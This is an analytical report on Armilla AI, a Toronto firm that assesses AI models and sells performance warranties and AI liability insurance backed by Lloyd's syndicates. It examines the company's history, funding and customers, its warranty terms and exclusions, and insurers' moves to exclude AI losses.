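# Armilla AI: model assessment, performance warranties and liability insurance for AI failures

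## Armilla's origins, investors and customers

Armilla AI is a Toronto company that sells insurance against failures of artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Its main product is liability insurance, which covers claims that others bring against the policyholder, including legal costs. The company's main sales page, *Purpose-Built AI Liability Insurance*, addresses two groups of buyers. The first is developers and vendors that sell AI products to other businesses, which Armilla says now ask for proof of insurance before they sign. The second is deployers, which use AI in their own products or operations, whether they built the system or bought it.

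Armilla describes its policy as affirmative cover, meaning that the wording names the insured risk. Most companies already have insurance for general liability, cyber attacks or professional mistakes, but many of those policies were written before generative AI. If an older policy neither names nor excludes an AI loss, the policyholder cannot be sure that the insurer will pay, a situation insurers call "silent AI". Armilla markets its policy as a way to avoid this uncertainty.

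Armilla began with software for testing other companies' models. It then added a performance warranty, a promise to pay if an AI product performs below an agreed level on a measure such as accuracy. Liability insurance came later.

### Who carries the risk

Armilla is a managing general agent (MGA), a firm that designs, prices and sells policies for insurers. The insurers carry the risk and fund the claims. Armilla is also a coverholder, the Lloyd's of London term for a firm that Lloyd's insurers have authorised to issue policies on their behalf. In the United States, coverholders are commonly called MGAs, according to the Lloyd's *Coverholder Guide* (2021).

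Lloyd's is a marketplace, not an insurer, and a corporation runs and regulates it. The insurers are syndicates, which are groups of members who put up capital together. A managing agent runs each syndicate day to day and employs its underwriters. It can delegate some of that work to a coverholder through a contract called a binding authority. The contract sets the kinds of risk the coverholder may accept, the highest limits it may offer, the deductibles and the total premium it may take on. Within those terms, the coverholder can commit the syndicate's money without asking first.

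Armilla sells its insurance through licensed brokers in the United States and Canada. Its legal notice restricts the cover to surplus lines brokers, who may place business with insurers outside a US state's ordinary licensing system. The broker submits the application, and Armilla examines the AI system, sets a price and issues the policy. Hemmadi (2025), in *Insurance firms want to cash in on the AI boom*, reported that Armilla takes a cut of the premiums, while Chaucer, a London insurer, and Axis Capital of Bermuda back the policies. Chaucer leads the binding authority, or binder, according to Insurance Journal (2025). Armilla now lists a third carrier, Convex.

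In an example Armilla gives, a retailer's chatbot quotes a refund policy that the retailer does not offer, and customers bring a class action for the promised refunds. The retailer pays the deductible, which is the first part of the loss. The insurers then pay the rest of the settlement and the agreed defence costs, up to the policy's limit. Armilla may have little say over the claim, because managing agents at Lloyd's typically handle large or contentious claims themselves and, according to Lloyd's, very rarely let a coverholder decline a claim without referring it back to them.

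The insurers may in turn be insured by reinsurers, which reimburse part of their losses under a separate contract and normally have no dealings with the policyholder. Armilla names no reinsurer for its liability policy. The warranty is arranged differently, and VentureBeat reported at its launch that buyers would get their money back through Swiss Re, Greenlight Re and Chaucer. With both products, customers depend on the solvency of established carriers, which matters because the company issuing the contracts had a team of 12 in May 2025.

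### From testing models to insuring them

Armilla AI was founded in 2020, according to the company's *About Armilla* and *Armilla AI*, a profile on the Lloyd's website, though some sources give 2019. It launched publicly in October 2021, when it announced a platform that ran more than 50 automated tests on machine-learning models for accuracy, robustness, bias and changes in the incoming data. Karthik Ramakrishnan, then chief product officer, said the tests had already found hidden biases against new immigrants in credit decisions, and faults in models that charged single women more for home insurance.

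Banks were the natural first market because their risk and compliance teams must validate a model, or check that it works as intended, before the business relies on it. *Armilla AI*, a short profile by the start-up programme Creative Destruction Lab, credits the platform with cutting validation from several months to one hour. That figure is promotional and is not tied to a named bank, but it shows that the young company was selling faster validation to these teams.

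Sources differ on whether Armilla had two co-founders or three. The launch release calls Dan Adamson chief executive and co-founder. Borthwick (2021), in *Startup aims to make it easier to deploy trustworthy and responsible AI*, interviewed Adamson a month later and named three co-founders: Adamson, Ramakrishnan and Rahm Hafiz. Adamson and Hafiz had worked together at OutsideIQ, which built AI for finance and insurance until the compliance firm Exiger bought it in 2017. Ramakrishnan came from Element AI, a Canadian AI company. The start-up accelerator Y Combinator took Armilla into its Winter 2022 batch, and a copy of its directory entry, *Armilla AI*, lists only Adamson and Ramakrishnan. The three-founder account is better supported because it dates from the company's first weeks in public and because Hemmadi (2024), in *Armilla AI hires TD executive as it chases insurance business*, also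 calls Hafiz a co-founder.

Armilla's business stayed the same for a while after Y Combinator. In September 2022, when announcing a research partnership with the Montreal institute Mila, Armilla AI (2022) still presented itself as a quality assurance platform for machine-learning scientists. That changed in 2023 at Lloyd's Lab, the market's accelerator for new insurance ideas, where Armilla designed its warranty and liability policy and secured commitments from syndicates to carry more of the risk. An earlier version of Lloyd's' *Armilla AI*, written during this transition, lists the company type as "MGA (planned)" and describes the work as evaluations, audits and due diligence.

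By then Armilla had one business that protected AI systems against attack and error, and another that proposed to insure them. Adamson told VentureBeat that there was "an inherent conflict" in making a system more robust and then insuring it. Insurers would be relying on the firm that sold the safeguards to judge them. The security business became a separate company, AutoAlign, in April 2024, with Adamson as interim chief executive and Hafiz as chief technology officer. AutoAlign said the split was also needed because each business required its own company to serve customers properly. Its first product, Sidecar, runs alongside a language model and prompts it to correct responses that break the client's rules.

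The exact date of Adamson's departure is less clear. Hemmadi says Hafiz left at the start of 2024, when some executives spun out the security products. By mid-February, Ramakrishnan was speaking publicly as chief executive. AutoAlign's release said that Adamson would stay involved with Armilla. Of the three founders, only Ramakrishnan appears on Armilla's current team page.

The leaders who joined later had insurance experience. Jerry Gupta, a former senior vice president at Swiss Re who had helped to shape the warranty, joined in early 2024. Baiju Devani replaced Hafiz as chief technology officer that October. He had run AI units at TD Bank and, before that, been chief data officer of the insurer Aviva's Canadian operations. Ramakrishnan explained to Hemmadi that understanding the models was not enough without "the actuarial modelling and pricing for insurance".

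Armilla became a Lloyd's coverholder in the same year and says it was the first one dedicated solely to AI liability. Its Lloyd's profile contains a similar claim, but is written in the first person ("our deep technical expertise"), which suggests that Armilla supplied the text. The approval does show some outside support, because Lloyd's makes it conditional on the firm signing a binding authority agreement within six months, which requires at least one managing agent willing to delegate authority to it. Armilla AI's *Launching with Lloyd's* (2025) gives the company's reasons for choosing the market, including licences in more than 200 territories and underwriters used to unfamiliar risks. The liability policy followed in April 2025.

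### Funding

Armilla's first announced funding was $1.5 million at its 2021 launch, from investor Naval Ravikant's Spearhead fund, Two Small Fish Ventures and C2 Ventures. Yoshua Bengio, the Turing Award winner who founded Mila, also invested, as did Nicolas Chapados and Jean-François Gagné.

A seed round led by Mistral Venture Partners, a Canadian fund, followed in February 2024. Armilla AI (2024) listed the other participants as MS&AD Ventures, SixThirty Ventures, Morgan Creek Digital, Y Combinator, Greenlight Re and Chaucer. The release gives the amount as "$4.5M" without specifying the currency. *Armilla AI C$4.5 million seeding funding*, a notice from the Canadian law firm Torys, gives it in Canadian dollars, while some of the trade press, including InsurTech Insights' *Armilla AI Raises US$4.5 Million Seed Funding Round to Mitigate AI Risks*, gives it in US dollars.

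Torys's figure, in Canadian dollars, is more likely to be correct. Ramakrishnan told Hemmadi in October 2024 that the company had raised about US$5.5 million in all, and the data firm PitchBook listed US$5.48 million the following May. Two rounds of US$4.5 million and US$1.5 million would exceed that total. At the exchange rate of the time, C$4.5 million was worth roughly US$3.3 million, which brings the two rounds to about US$4.8 million and leaves room for smaller sums. This evidence is not conclusive, because the 2021 release does not specify its currency either.

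Some company databases also list a US$25 million funding round in January 2026. This looks like a mistake. Armilla AI (2026) announced that month that its liability policy would offer limits of up to $25 million per organisation, which is the most the insurers would pay, not an investment in Armilla. FinTech Global's *Armilla AI raises $25m to expand AI liability coverage* (2026) then reported that the company had raised that sum, citing an FF News item that repeats Armilla's release about coverage. The FinTech Global article names no investor and places the company in the United States. A round of that size would have been more than four times everything Armilla had raised by May 2025.

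Two of Armilla's seed investors, Chaucer and Greenlight Re, also back its products. Chaucer leads the liability binder, and Armilla AI's *Protecting AI Solution Developers with Guaranteed Performance* names both companies as backers of the warranty products. Both have a reason to care about sound underwriting, since they lose money on bad risks whatever Armilla earns in commission. Their financial ties also mean that their praise of Armilla is not independent. Chaucer's head of innovation provides a testimonial that appears among those of customers on Armilla's sales page, and Greenlight's head of innovation vouched for Armilla's technical understanding in the release announcing Greenlight's investment.

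### Customers and sectors

Few of Armilla's customers are publicly named. TELUS, the Canadian telecommunications company, engaged Armilla to evaluate a generative AI support tool, and TELUS's director of data ethics says the evaluation raised confidence in the tool's quality and safety. Private AI, which sells software that removes personal details from data, bought a warranty on that software's accuracy. MKIII offered a warranty on the accuracy of its loan model and insured that warranty through a contractual liability insurance policy (CLIP), which covers what a seller owes customers under its own warranty. BUDDI AI, whose software turns patient records into billing codes, was an earlier buyer.

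All four bought an assessment or a warranty. None is on record as holding the liability policy, which is now Armilla's flagship product. That may just be discretion, as companies have little reason to advertise that they are insured against lawsuits. The warranty buyers' comments are about help with selling, and don't mention claims. Private AI's chief executive calls the warranty an asset "in sales cycles", and BUDDI AI's told VentureBeat that it had shortened sales to hospitals.

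The only description of Armilla's wider customer base comes from the company. In January 2026 it said it served firms ranging from AI scale-ups to Fortune 1000 companies, but did not name them. Ramakrishnan declined to disclose revenue in October 2024, and in May 2025 said only that business had been brisk since the launch a few weeks earlier. The sales page lists financial services, insurance, hiring, telecommunications, retail, professional services and software as the sectors Armilla serves. The list omits healthcare, although the January 2026 release called it a priority and one of Armilla's first warranty customers was in that field.

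Armilla also says it has completed more than 500 evaluations of AI systems across regulated industries. Trade reports repeat this number from the company's release without providing their own count. VentureBeat reported at the warranty's launch that an assessment on Armilla's platform could take a matter of hours, so depending on what Armilla counts as an evaluation, the total could represent anything from a detailed record of AI failures to a large number of quick checks.

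### Assurance or insurance

By 2025 the company had an established testing business, a newer insurance business and a small staff. The Ivey Business School in Ontario made this the subject of a teaching case. In the Lawrence National Centre for Policy and Management's summary, *Virtually Guaranteed by Armilla AI* (2025), Ramakrishnan has three offerings at different stages of maturity and must choose whether to pursue the proven assurance product, the emerging insurance market or both. The summary credits Ramakrishnan alone with founding the company. On its page for Teodorescu and Mostafa's *Virtually Guaranteed by Armilla AI*, the publisher describes the case as a trade-off between focus and diversification for a start-up with limited resources.

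Armilla had a reasonable case for staying with assurance, which had paying customers and didn't require an insurer's consent. The AI insurance market was still small. Hemmadi cites a Deloitte estimate of US$80 million in premiums worldwide for 2025, rising to US$4.77 billion by 2032. Ramakrishnan acknowledged that there was little loss history to use in setting prices. But an MGA can grow using its carriers' capital, and Armilla could offer its years of experience testing models to insurers without that experience.

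Armilla chose to focus on insurance. Its current site carries the slogan "One focus: AI liability" and describes the evaluations as the work of its first years. Testing continues, but the underwriters now use a technical evaluation of each system to decide what to charge. Armilla also still sells the warranty, which has its own page and is promoted with the MKIII case, so the company's focus is somewhat broader than the slogan suggests.

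## Model assessments and performance warranties

Armilla issues a performance warranty only after it has tested the model, so what the warranty covers depends on the test. Armilla AI's *Armilla Launches Armilla Guaranteed™* (2023) introduced the assessment and the warranty together. A model that passes a third-party assessment (a test by someone other than its maker or user) earns a badge called Armilla Verified. The model's buyer can then get a warranty called Armilla Guaranteed.

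### From the use case to the threshold

Armilla begins an assessment by asking the vendor about its data, its model, the intended use and how it tests its software. According to Armilla AI's *Guarantee performance, accelerate sales*, Armilla then writes a test plan and runs it. The assessment covers more than 100 factors in seven areas, including accuracy, bias, security and human oversight. Armilla says the whole process can take as little as one week.

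The measures that matter depend on the use case. Private AI's redaction software does more harm by missing a name than by blanking out a harmless word, so the main measure in Armilla AI's *Private AI’s PII Redaction Model* (2024) is the share of personal information that the software missed. Armilla also calculated precision (how much of what the software flagged was personal information) and recall (how much of the personal information it flagged).

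BUDDI AI, the medical-billing company, promises hospitals that its software will code more than 70% of patient charts each month at 95% accuracy. Either target alone would be easier to meet, because the software could reach 95% accuracy by passing every difficult chart to a human, or code 70% of charts by guessing. A performance measure can also be a business result. Armilla AI's *AI Warranties Gain Ground* (2025) gives the example of a chatbot that cuts the number of calls passed to staff by 20%.

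As well as measuring accuracy on clean data, Armilla tests fairness by checking whether results change with characteristics such as race or gender. It tests robustness by damaging the input. For Private AI, it changed the capitalisation and added the kind of errors that scanning software makes. To test resistance to attack, its testers try to break the model's safeguards, a practice known as red-teaming.

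The most detailed public results concern SkyHive, whose models extract skills from résumés. SkyHive (2024) reported that the assessors ran résumés from four countries through the model twice, once anonymised and once with race, gender, age and years of experience included. The two sets of skills overlapped by 97.5%. When the assessors inserted irrelevant text, such as passages from old novels, the model still identified skills with 95% accuracy. Replacing the names of skills with synonyms reduced the overlap by 19%. The review also included the bias audit that New York City's Local Law 144 requires for automated hiring tools. This audit compares how often a tool selects candidates from different groups, and the results were within acceptable limits.

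SkyHive announced all this under a headline calling its models free of AI bias, which is more than the test showed. A model whose output changes little when given a label for race or gender might still find fewer skills in the résumés of people who describe the same experience in different words. The synonym result makes this a real possibility. The New York audit is relevant here, but SkyHive published neither the ratios nor the number of résumés.

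Armilla relies on the vendor for much of its evidence. According to *Armilla Verified*, its entry in the OECD's catalogue of AI tools, an assessment depends on access to the model, usually through a programming interface, and on a representative sample of training and test data from the developer. Armilla acknowledges that the sample directly affects the results. In its assessment for Private AI, it added outside datasets and some of its own, which reduces the risk of testing only on easy examples supplied by the vendor.

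The choice of denominator can also make a model look more accurate than it is. Private AI reported that the personal information its model missed came to less than 1% of all the words in a 109,000-word test set, or fewer than 1,090 words. If one word in twenty was personal, or 5,450 in all, a model could miss almost a fifth of them and still meet that figure. Armilla measured recall, the share of personal information the model found, but neither company's announcement includes the score.

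After an assessment, the vendor receives an internal report with suggested fixes and a public one for customers, according to Armilla AI's *Solutions for AI assessment & risk transfer*. Armilla also states the model's expected limitations, and a warranty refers back to the assessment for the metrics that the model must meet. Armilla has not published how it gets from a test score to a threshold. The threshold can't sensibly equal the score, because a model that is right 95% of the time will fall below 95% in about half of all samples by chance alone. A threshold well below the score avoids these false alarms but gives the buyer a weaker guarantee.

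### Standards and the Responsible AI Institute

Armilla says it follows the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). This voluntary framework groups the work under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. Armilla's steps fit these fairly well. Its questions to the vendor cover governance and the context of use, its tests cover measurement, and its suggested fixes and warranty help manage the remaining risk.

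Armilla AI's *Assess Risk With the AI Experts* also lists the EU AI Act, Colorado's AI Act and ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. The EU law sets requirements for high-risk systems, including many used in hiring and lending. These requirements cover data quality, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity and human oversight, and they overlap heavily with Armilla's seven areas. The NIST framework and the EU law supply topics to examine but no pass mark for, say, a loan model, so Armilla and its client must still decide what score is good enough. The badge also does not replace the EU law's compliance procedures.

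In December 2023, Armilla announced a partnership with the Responsible AI Institute, a nonprofit that was developing a certification framework for AI and whose members included Amazon Web Services and Shell (Armilla AI, 2023). Members could combine the institute's own product assessment, which follows the NIST framework, with Armilla's warranty. Armilla also planned to help test the institute's new RAISE Benchmarks.

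Armilla earns money by insuring the same models it assesses, which raises doubts about its impartiality. The partnership could have eased this concern because a nonprofit would do some of the assessing. However, the institute already had a connection to Armilla, having given it the institute's 2023 award for most outstanding product. It is also unclear from the announcement whether the institute's assessment could replace Armilla's or only accompany it.

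Armilla has not published its full list of factors, their weights, its pass marks or the share of models that fail, so outsiders can't repeat its tests or tell how strict its standards are. Armilla AI's *Accend's Business Risk Evaluation System* (2024) covers a product that uses a language model to rate the risk of business customers. It describes accuracy as high and mentions slight variation between runs, but gives no figure for either. The UK government's technology department, DSIT, has also published a case study of the assessment, but both the OECD and DSIT's *Portfolio of AI assurance techniques* state that a listing is not an endorsement.

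### The 2023 warranty

Armilla's warranty refunds the buyer's licence fee if a verified model misses its targets. Swiss Re, Greenlight Re and Chaucer backed it at launch. The fullest public account of the terms is the *AI Software Performance Warranty Sample Term Sheet*, which the insurance broker One80 Intermediaries posted in June 2024. Actual contracts may differ from the sample.

Under the sample terms, the insured party is the buyer of the model. Cover lasts one year, is renewable and has no deductible. It pays at most the annual cost of the model. The premium is 3% to 5% of the subscription. There is also an assessment fee of $10,000 to $20,000, charged once per model regardless of how many clients buy it. If the model underperforms, the buyer must notify the vendor and allow it a set period to fix the problem before asking Armilla for reimbursement.

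For a company that pays $200,000 a year for a model, the premium is $6,000 to $10,000 and the maximum payout is $200,000. The premiums cover full payouts only if at most 3% to 5% of such warranties fail, and commissions and running costs lower that limit. The limit is the same for every customer because the premium and the maximum payout both rise in proportion to the subscription price.

A buyer who bears the whole assessment fee pays $16,000 to $30,000 in total in the first year, or 8% to 15% of the subscription. If ten buyers share the fee, each pays $7,000 to $12,000, or 3.5% to 6%. The warranty therefore makes most sense for a model with many customers. Such a model also exposes the insurers to correlated losses, because a single fault could entitle all its buyers to refunds at once. For ten buyers, the refunds would cost $2 million, at least 20 times the year's premium on that model.

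### Which failures remain covered

The sample terms exclude many of the ways in which AI products go wrong. The warranty does not pay if:

- the vendor modifies the model in a way that changes its performance
- the buyer's data are missing, inaccurate, incomplete or misleading compared with the data that Armilla evaluated
- the buyer uses the model for something other than its intended purpose, or in a way that falls within its stated limitations
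- the failure results from a cyber attack or an adversarial attack (an input designed to fool the model), or the buyer's cyber insurance covers the incident
- the system that hosts the model is unavailable
- the fault lies in processing steps before or after the model that were outside the assessment

The warranty excludes stated limitations, so a thorough assessment can reduce the cover. For example, if a report on a résumé model listed synonyms as a limitation, a buyer could not claim for errors that synonyms caused.

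Sellers have legal reasons to keep a warranty narrow. *A Regulatory Assessment of AI Performance Guarantees*, by the lawyers Selarnick and Hoffnagle (2025), explains that US regulators may treat a guarantee as insurance, which requires a licence, if it covers risks outside the seller's control or is not incidental to another business. It advises companies to exclude outside events, keep limits close to the product's price and include the cost of the warranty in that price. The sample terms follow the first two suggestions but charge a separate premium. The promise also comes from Armilla, which doesn't control the vendor's model, so this version of the warranty is closer to insurance than a vendor's own guarantee would be.

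Another clause makes it unclear what Armilla is promising. In the main grant of cover, Armilla warrants that the vendor's services will meet the metrics in the assessment, so it pays when the model misses its target. But the list of exclusions ends with a statement that Armilla is "only warranting the effectiveness and accuracy of the AI Verification Services", which might mean it pays only if its own test was wrong.

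The clearest remaining claim is for a model that still misses its target after the vendor has had time to fix it, even though nobody has changed or attacked the model and it is doing its intended job on data like the test data. This can happen if the test sample was too small or too easy, or if the model does worse for a group of users who were rare in the sample. Language models can also answer the same question differently each time, so a short test may miss some of their errors.

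Coverage is less clear for model drift, a fall in performance as real-world data move away from the training data. Data from a changed market can be complete and accurate, which suggests the drift is covered, but an insurer could call them misleading compared with the old data. Coverage is also unclear when a vendor builds on another company's language model and that company updates it, because the exclusion mentions only modifications by the vendor.

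The terms may have widened since 2024. Armilla AI now gives the example of a bank's AI assistant whose warranty supports "resistance to jailbreaking" (tricking a model into ignoring its rules). The sample terms would probably exclude jailbreaking as an adversarial attack. Armilla has not published newer terms that show whether such a failure now leads to a payment.

### The MKIII loan model

In November 2025, Armilla AI (2025) announced a warranty for a model that predicts loan defaults, which MKIII supplies to credit unions (lenders owned by their members). The model evaluates more than 4,000 variables per borrower and draws on more than 5 million past loans. Armilla tested the model's performance, fairness and robustness, and set accuracy thresholds. If accuracy falls below them, the warranty pays compensation for "verified losses".

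Here the seller makes the promise and Armilla's CLIP funds it, according to Armilla AI's *AI Insurance Tailored to Your Needs*. IRMI, a publisher of insurance reference material, illustrates such policies with a car dealer that sells a service contract. The dealer spends $2,000 repairing a customer's engine, and the insurer reimburses the dealer. If the dealer has gone bankrupt, the customer can often claim from the insurer directly. A credit union might also be able to claim directly if MKIII went bankrupt, but that depends on wording that is not public.

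A seller may need this policy even if it already has errors and omissions (E&O) insurance, which covers liability for mistakes in professional or technology services. Armilla AI's *AI Insurance* points out that standard E&O policies for technology companies exclude many liabilities that a company takes on by contract, often including performance guarantees.

Compensation for losses can be worth far more than a refund. Suppose a credit union lends $50 million using the model, which predicts that defaults will cost 2% of that sum. If they cost 3%, the extra loss is $500,000. Refunding a $200,000 subscription would leave $300,000 uncovered, while a warranty based on losses could pay the full amount if its limit were high enough.

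The credit union would have to prove the loss, however, and the model's accuracy would have to be below the threshold. The second condition might not be met in a recession, when nearly all borrowers become riskier. A model can still rank them in the right order while defaults rise, so if the contract measures accuracy by ranking, the credit union would receive no payout.

Armilla has not published the warranty's accuracy measure, threshold, limit or price. It says the warranty helps reduce capital reserve requirements and removes the need for long pilot phases, but cites no regulator or credit union in support. The German reinsurer Munich Re also backs the same model with its aiSure guarantee, according to its *Case Study* of August 2025, but how the warranty relates to that guarantee is unclear.

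### The warranty as a signal

A warranty can be useful even if it rarely pays out. Buyers struggle to judge AI products in advance, and any vendor can claim high accuracy, but a guarantee costs more for the seller of a bad product. On a $200,000 subscription, full refunds would cost a vendor an average of $2,000 a year if its model had a 1% chance of failing, and $40,000 if the chance were 20%. A vendor with a better model can more easily afford to offer a warranty, so buyers can treat the offer as some evidence of quality.

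Insurance changes this argument because the vendor no longer pays for the refunds. The signal is now the insurers' willingness to cover the model. At a premium of 3% to 5%, they would lose heavily on models that failed a fifth of the time, so their acceptance suggests that they expect far fewer failures. Ordinary auditors don't put their own money at risk in this way. Accend's co-founder similarly said, in Armilla's own marketing, that Armilla could offer a warranty "unlike other third-party auditors".

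Even a weak model is cheap to insure if the warranty's terms are narrow. Cybersecurity companies have sold warranties since 2014, and *A History of Cyber Risk Transfer* (Woods and Wolff, 2024) found that they often covered much less than they appeared to. The backup company Rubrik advertised a $5 million warranty, but only customers storing five petabytes of data qualified for that sum. Customers storing half a petabyte or less got $250,000. Two other warranties advertised a limit of $1 million but paid only $1,000 per infected machine, so a customer would need 1,000 infected machines to collect the full amount.

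Customers also had to meet demanding conditions. Sophos' *MDR Warranty*, for instance, applies only if the customer installs the company's software on every server and device. Woods and Wolff conclude that the gaps in cover protected sellers from payouts but left customers' demand for real protection unmet, and they call these warranties a sideshow to cyber insurance. They see some value in the warranties as a way for vendors to stand out from competitors that refuse to accept liability.

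Armilla's warranty avoids some of these faults. The limit in the sample warranty is the price of the model, so there is no large advertised figure for the small print to reduce, and Armilla tests the product before anyone backs it. However, the exclusions are similar, and so is the lack of data on payouts. At a security conference, a salesperson for another company told one of the two researchers, as proof of a good product, that the company had never paid out on its warranty. The researchers thought it implausible that none of its customers had suffered an incident. Armilla has published no record of warranty claims either, so a buyer has to judge the warranty mainly by its written terms.

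## The AI liability policy and competing cover

Armilla's liability policy is meant to cover a company whose customers sue it over a model's mistakes, a loss that a performance warranty does not cover. The policy is worth its premium only where the company's existing insurers would refuse a claim, dispute it or pay too little.

### Silent AI and the new exclusions

Most insurers have taken no public position on AI. *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses* (Hinton, 2026) summarises a September 2026 report on insurers' regulatory filings by Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson of the research organisation RAND. Some insurers exclude AI losses and some explicitly cover them, but the largest group does neither. Romanosky and Robinson identified that group by elimination. They conclude that a policy that doesn't mention AI could still pay for AI losses, but that the silence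 makes a dispute more likely.

Disputes are likely because cover usually depends on what a lawsuit alleges, not on the technology involved. Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?*, a law firm's guide for policyholders, explains that a discrimination claim over an AI hiring tool would normally fall under employment practices insurance, and one over a software defect under technology E&O. Insurers are now narrowing their policies separately, so a claim can end up covered by none of them.

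The legal scholars Abraham and Sharkey (2026) argue in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence* that several existing kinds of policy already cover AI liability without naming it. They predict that fears about insuring AI will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. If they are right, some of Armilla's customers are paying twice for the same cover.

Even a policy that covers AI may pay very little. *Insurers launch cover for losses caused by AI chatbot errors* (2025), a Financial Times article reprinted by Armilla, cites Preet Gill, a broker at Lockton, as saying that a general policy with a $5 million limit might pay only $25,000 for AI-related liabilities. On a $1 million judgment, the policyholder would have to pay the other $975,000. Lockton sells Armilla's products, so Gill has an interest in the comparison, and the figure is an example rather than a market average.

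Insurers can end this uncertainty by excluding AI losses from their policies. Verisk, whose ISO unit writes standard forms for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The main one, CG 40 47, applies to general liability policies and removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (which includes defamation) arising from generative AI. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes the form's definition of generative AI, which covers any trained model able to create "content or responses". The word "responses" could extend the exclusion to a model that only produces a credit score. General liability policies rarely pay for purely financial losses anyway, so the exclusion matters less for a chatbot that misquotes a price than for one that defames somebody.

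The insurer W. R. Berkley went much further. Its exclusion for specialty policies bars any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. The insurer could refuse a claim merely because a plaintiff alleges that AI was involved. Hinton adds that the exclusion would apply to a securities lawsuit against an executive who had overstated what the company's AI could do.

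Exclusions have spread since then, at least in regulatory filings. CSIS counts more than 60 property and casualty insurers that filed for AI exclusions in 2026. It also cites a report in The Information that state regulators had approved more than 80% of such requests from subsidiaries of large insurers. Independent Agent's *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* gives a lower figure from presenters at Insuraviews, who saw just over 41% approved and less than 1% refused. The remaining filings were presumably undecided or withdrawn.

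Nobody knows how many customers have lost cover as a result. AIG secured approval for an exclusion but says it has no current plans to use it. Insurance Journal (2026) reported in July that insurers were still deciding whether to adopt exclusions and how broad to make them. By August, there were 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force, according to Rosanes (2026) in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, though one insurer may account for many records.

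Verisk was by then drafting further exclusions for AI agents, systems that take actions on a user's behalf. In October, John Doyle, the chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad AI exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). He also spoke of "very limited claim activity to date". Insurers are therefore withdrawing from a risk that has cost them little so far, and each withdrawal leaves a gap that Armilla can sell cover for.

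### The trigger in the 2025 policy

Chaucer (2025) announced the policy on 22 April 2025 as third-party liability insurance for US companies, covering claims brought anywhere in the world. An Armilla representative told Insurance Journal that launches in the UK and the European Union would follow, but Armilla's site still mentions only brokers in the United States and Canada.

Chaucer described the insured event as the "mechanical underperformance" of an AI system, including hallucinations (false or misleading outputs), model drift and other departures from expected behaviour. The policy paid for legal defence as well as damages. A week later, Armilla (2025) gave a looser description of the insured event that included "critical errors, hallucinations or inaccuracies leading to damages". A buyer could have read this as cover for any costly mistake.

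The Financial Times article shows that the policy was narrower than that. It would pay only if the insurer judged that the AI had performed below initial expectations, not for a mistake alone. Armilla's example was a chatbot whose rate of correct answers fell from 95% to 85%.

The policy insures the company against a rise in its chatbot's error rate. A chatbot that is right 95% of the time makes 500 errors in 10,000 answers, and if its accuracy falls to 85%, it makes 1,500. Someone harmed by one of the original 500 could sue and win, but the policy would pay nothing because the chatbot was working as well as the insurer expected. The company has to treat those errors as a running cost.

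Armilla's example leaves open which claims the insurers pay once accuracy has fallen. About 500 of the 1,500 errors would have happened anyway, but nobody can tell which ones. If the insurers pay for all 1,500, they cover errors that they would have refused to cover a month earlier. If they pay only for the extra 1,000, they have to cut the payment on every claim by a third.

An overall accuracy rate can also hide a serious fault. Suppose 2% of a retailer's customers ask about refunds, and the chatbot starts to get every one of those questions wrong. Overall accuracy falls by at most two percentage points, to about 93%. If the policy's threshold is 90%, the retailer could face a class action over refunds and have no cover, unless the policy measured refund answers separately.

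The Air Canada case shows how hard it could be to apply this trigger. In 2024 a tribunal ordered the airline to honour a discount that its chatbot had made up. Armilla said its policy would have covered the loss if the chatbot had performed worse than expected, but one invented discount can't show whether it had. Air Canada would have needed an agreed accuracy rate, and would have had to check enough other conversations to prove that the chatbot had fallen below it. According to CSIS, the loss was also only C$812, which is probably less than the deductible on any corporate policy. This kind of cover matters when a chatbot repeats the same mistake to thousands of people.

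A company needs records to prove a fall in accuracy. Hinton (2026), in *One AI Failure, Four Policies*, reports a warning from the insurer AXA XL and the security firm S-RM that organisations that don't log prompts, responses and tool calls will struggle to reconstruct an AI incident. Under a performance trigger, a company without these logs might be unable to show that its policy applies.

### The January 2026 expansion

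Armilla (2026) relaunched the policy with broader terms in January 2026. Armilla AI now lists six kinds of cover:

- **Model errors:** other people's financial losses from inaccurate or invented outputs
- **Model outputs:** claims such as defamation, breach of confidentiality and disclosure of trade secrets
- **Agent mistakes:** claims over an agent's wrong decisions or its failure to pass a problem to a human
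- **Privacy:** claims and investigations after a model reveals data without a security breach
- **Property damage:** damage that an underperforming AI system causes to someone else's property
- **Regulatory violations:** defence costs and fines in investigations under laws such as the EU AI Act

Armilla calls this "all risks" coverage, an insurance term for a policy that pays for everything it does not exclude, so a buyer cannot tell how much the policy covers without the list of exclusions. The six items do not mention bodily injury, which Verisk's form removes from general liability policies, although according to the release the policy now includes "traditional General Liability coverages". The items also do not mention copyright. In the litigation database that Romanosky and Robinson examined, 150 of 249 generative AI lawsuits concerned intellectual property or improper training. Those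 suits mostly target AI developers, so the omission matters more to them than to a retailer with a chatbot.

Armilla's site now lists a limit of up to US$5 million per model, which the January release did not mention, alongside the aggregate limit of US$25 million per company. A company with a single insured chatbot can therefore recover at most US$5 million and would need five insured models to reach the US$25 million limit.

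It is unclear whether every claim still depends on a performance threshold. In January, Armilla defined model errors as including "drift, or measurable underperformance", but the current description omits those words. In one of the three scenarios on its site, the policy pays out after a procurement agent "scheduled with an order-accuracy Model Metric" falls below that measure. The other two scenarios, about a chatbot and a loan model, mention no metric. However, the descriptions of property damage and regulatory cover still refer to underperformance.

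Probably some models have a threshold written into the policy and others do not. A threshold would make little sense for defamation, since a single false statement can do all the damage and no insurer would agree to an acceptable rate of libel. But a sales page is weak evidence of what a contract requires, and Armilla states on its site that coverage depends on the issued policy wording. Neither the site nor the launch releases include that wording or report a paid claim. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found no published loss records for any of the AI-specific products it surveyed.

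### Dividing a mixed loss

When a company buys a separate AI policy, its cyber insurer and its AI insurer can each say that the other should pay for a loss. In February 2026, Chaucer and Armilla launched Vanguard AI, a package of the two policies with rules for dividing losses between them.

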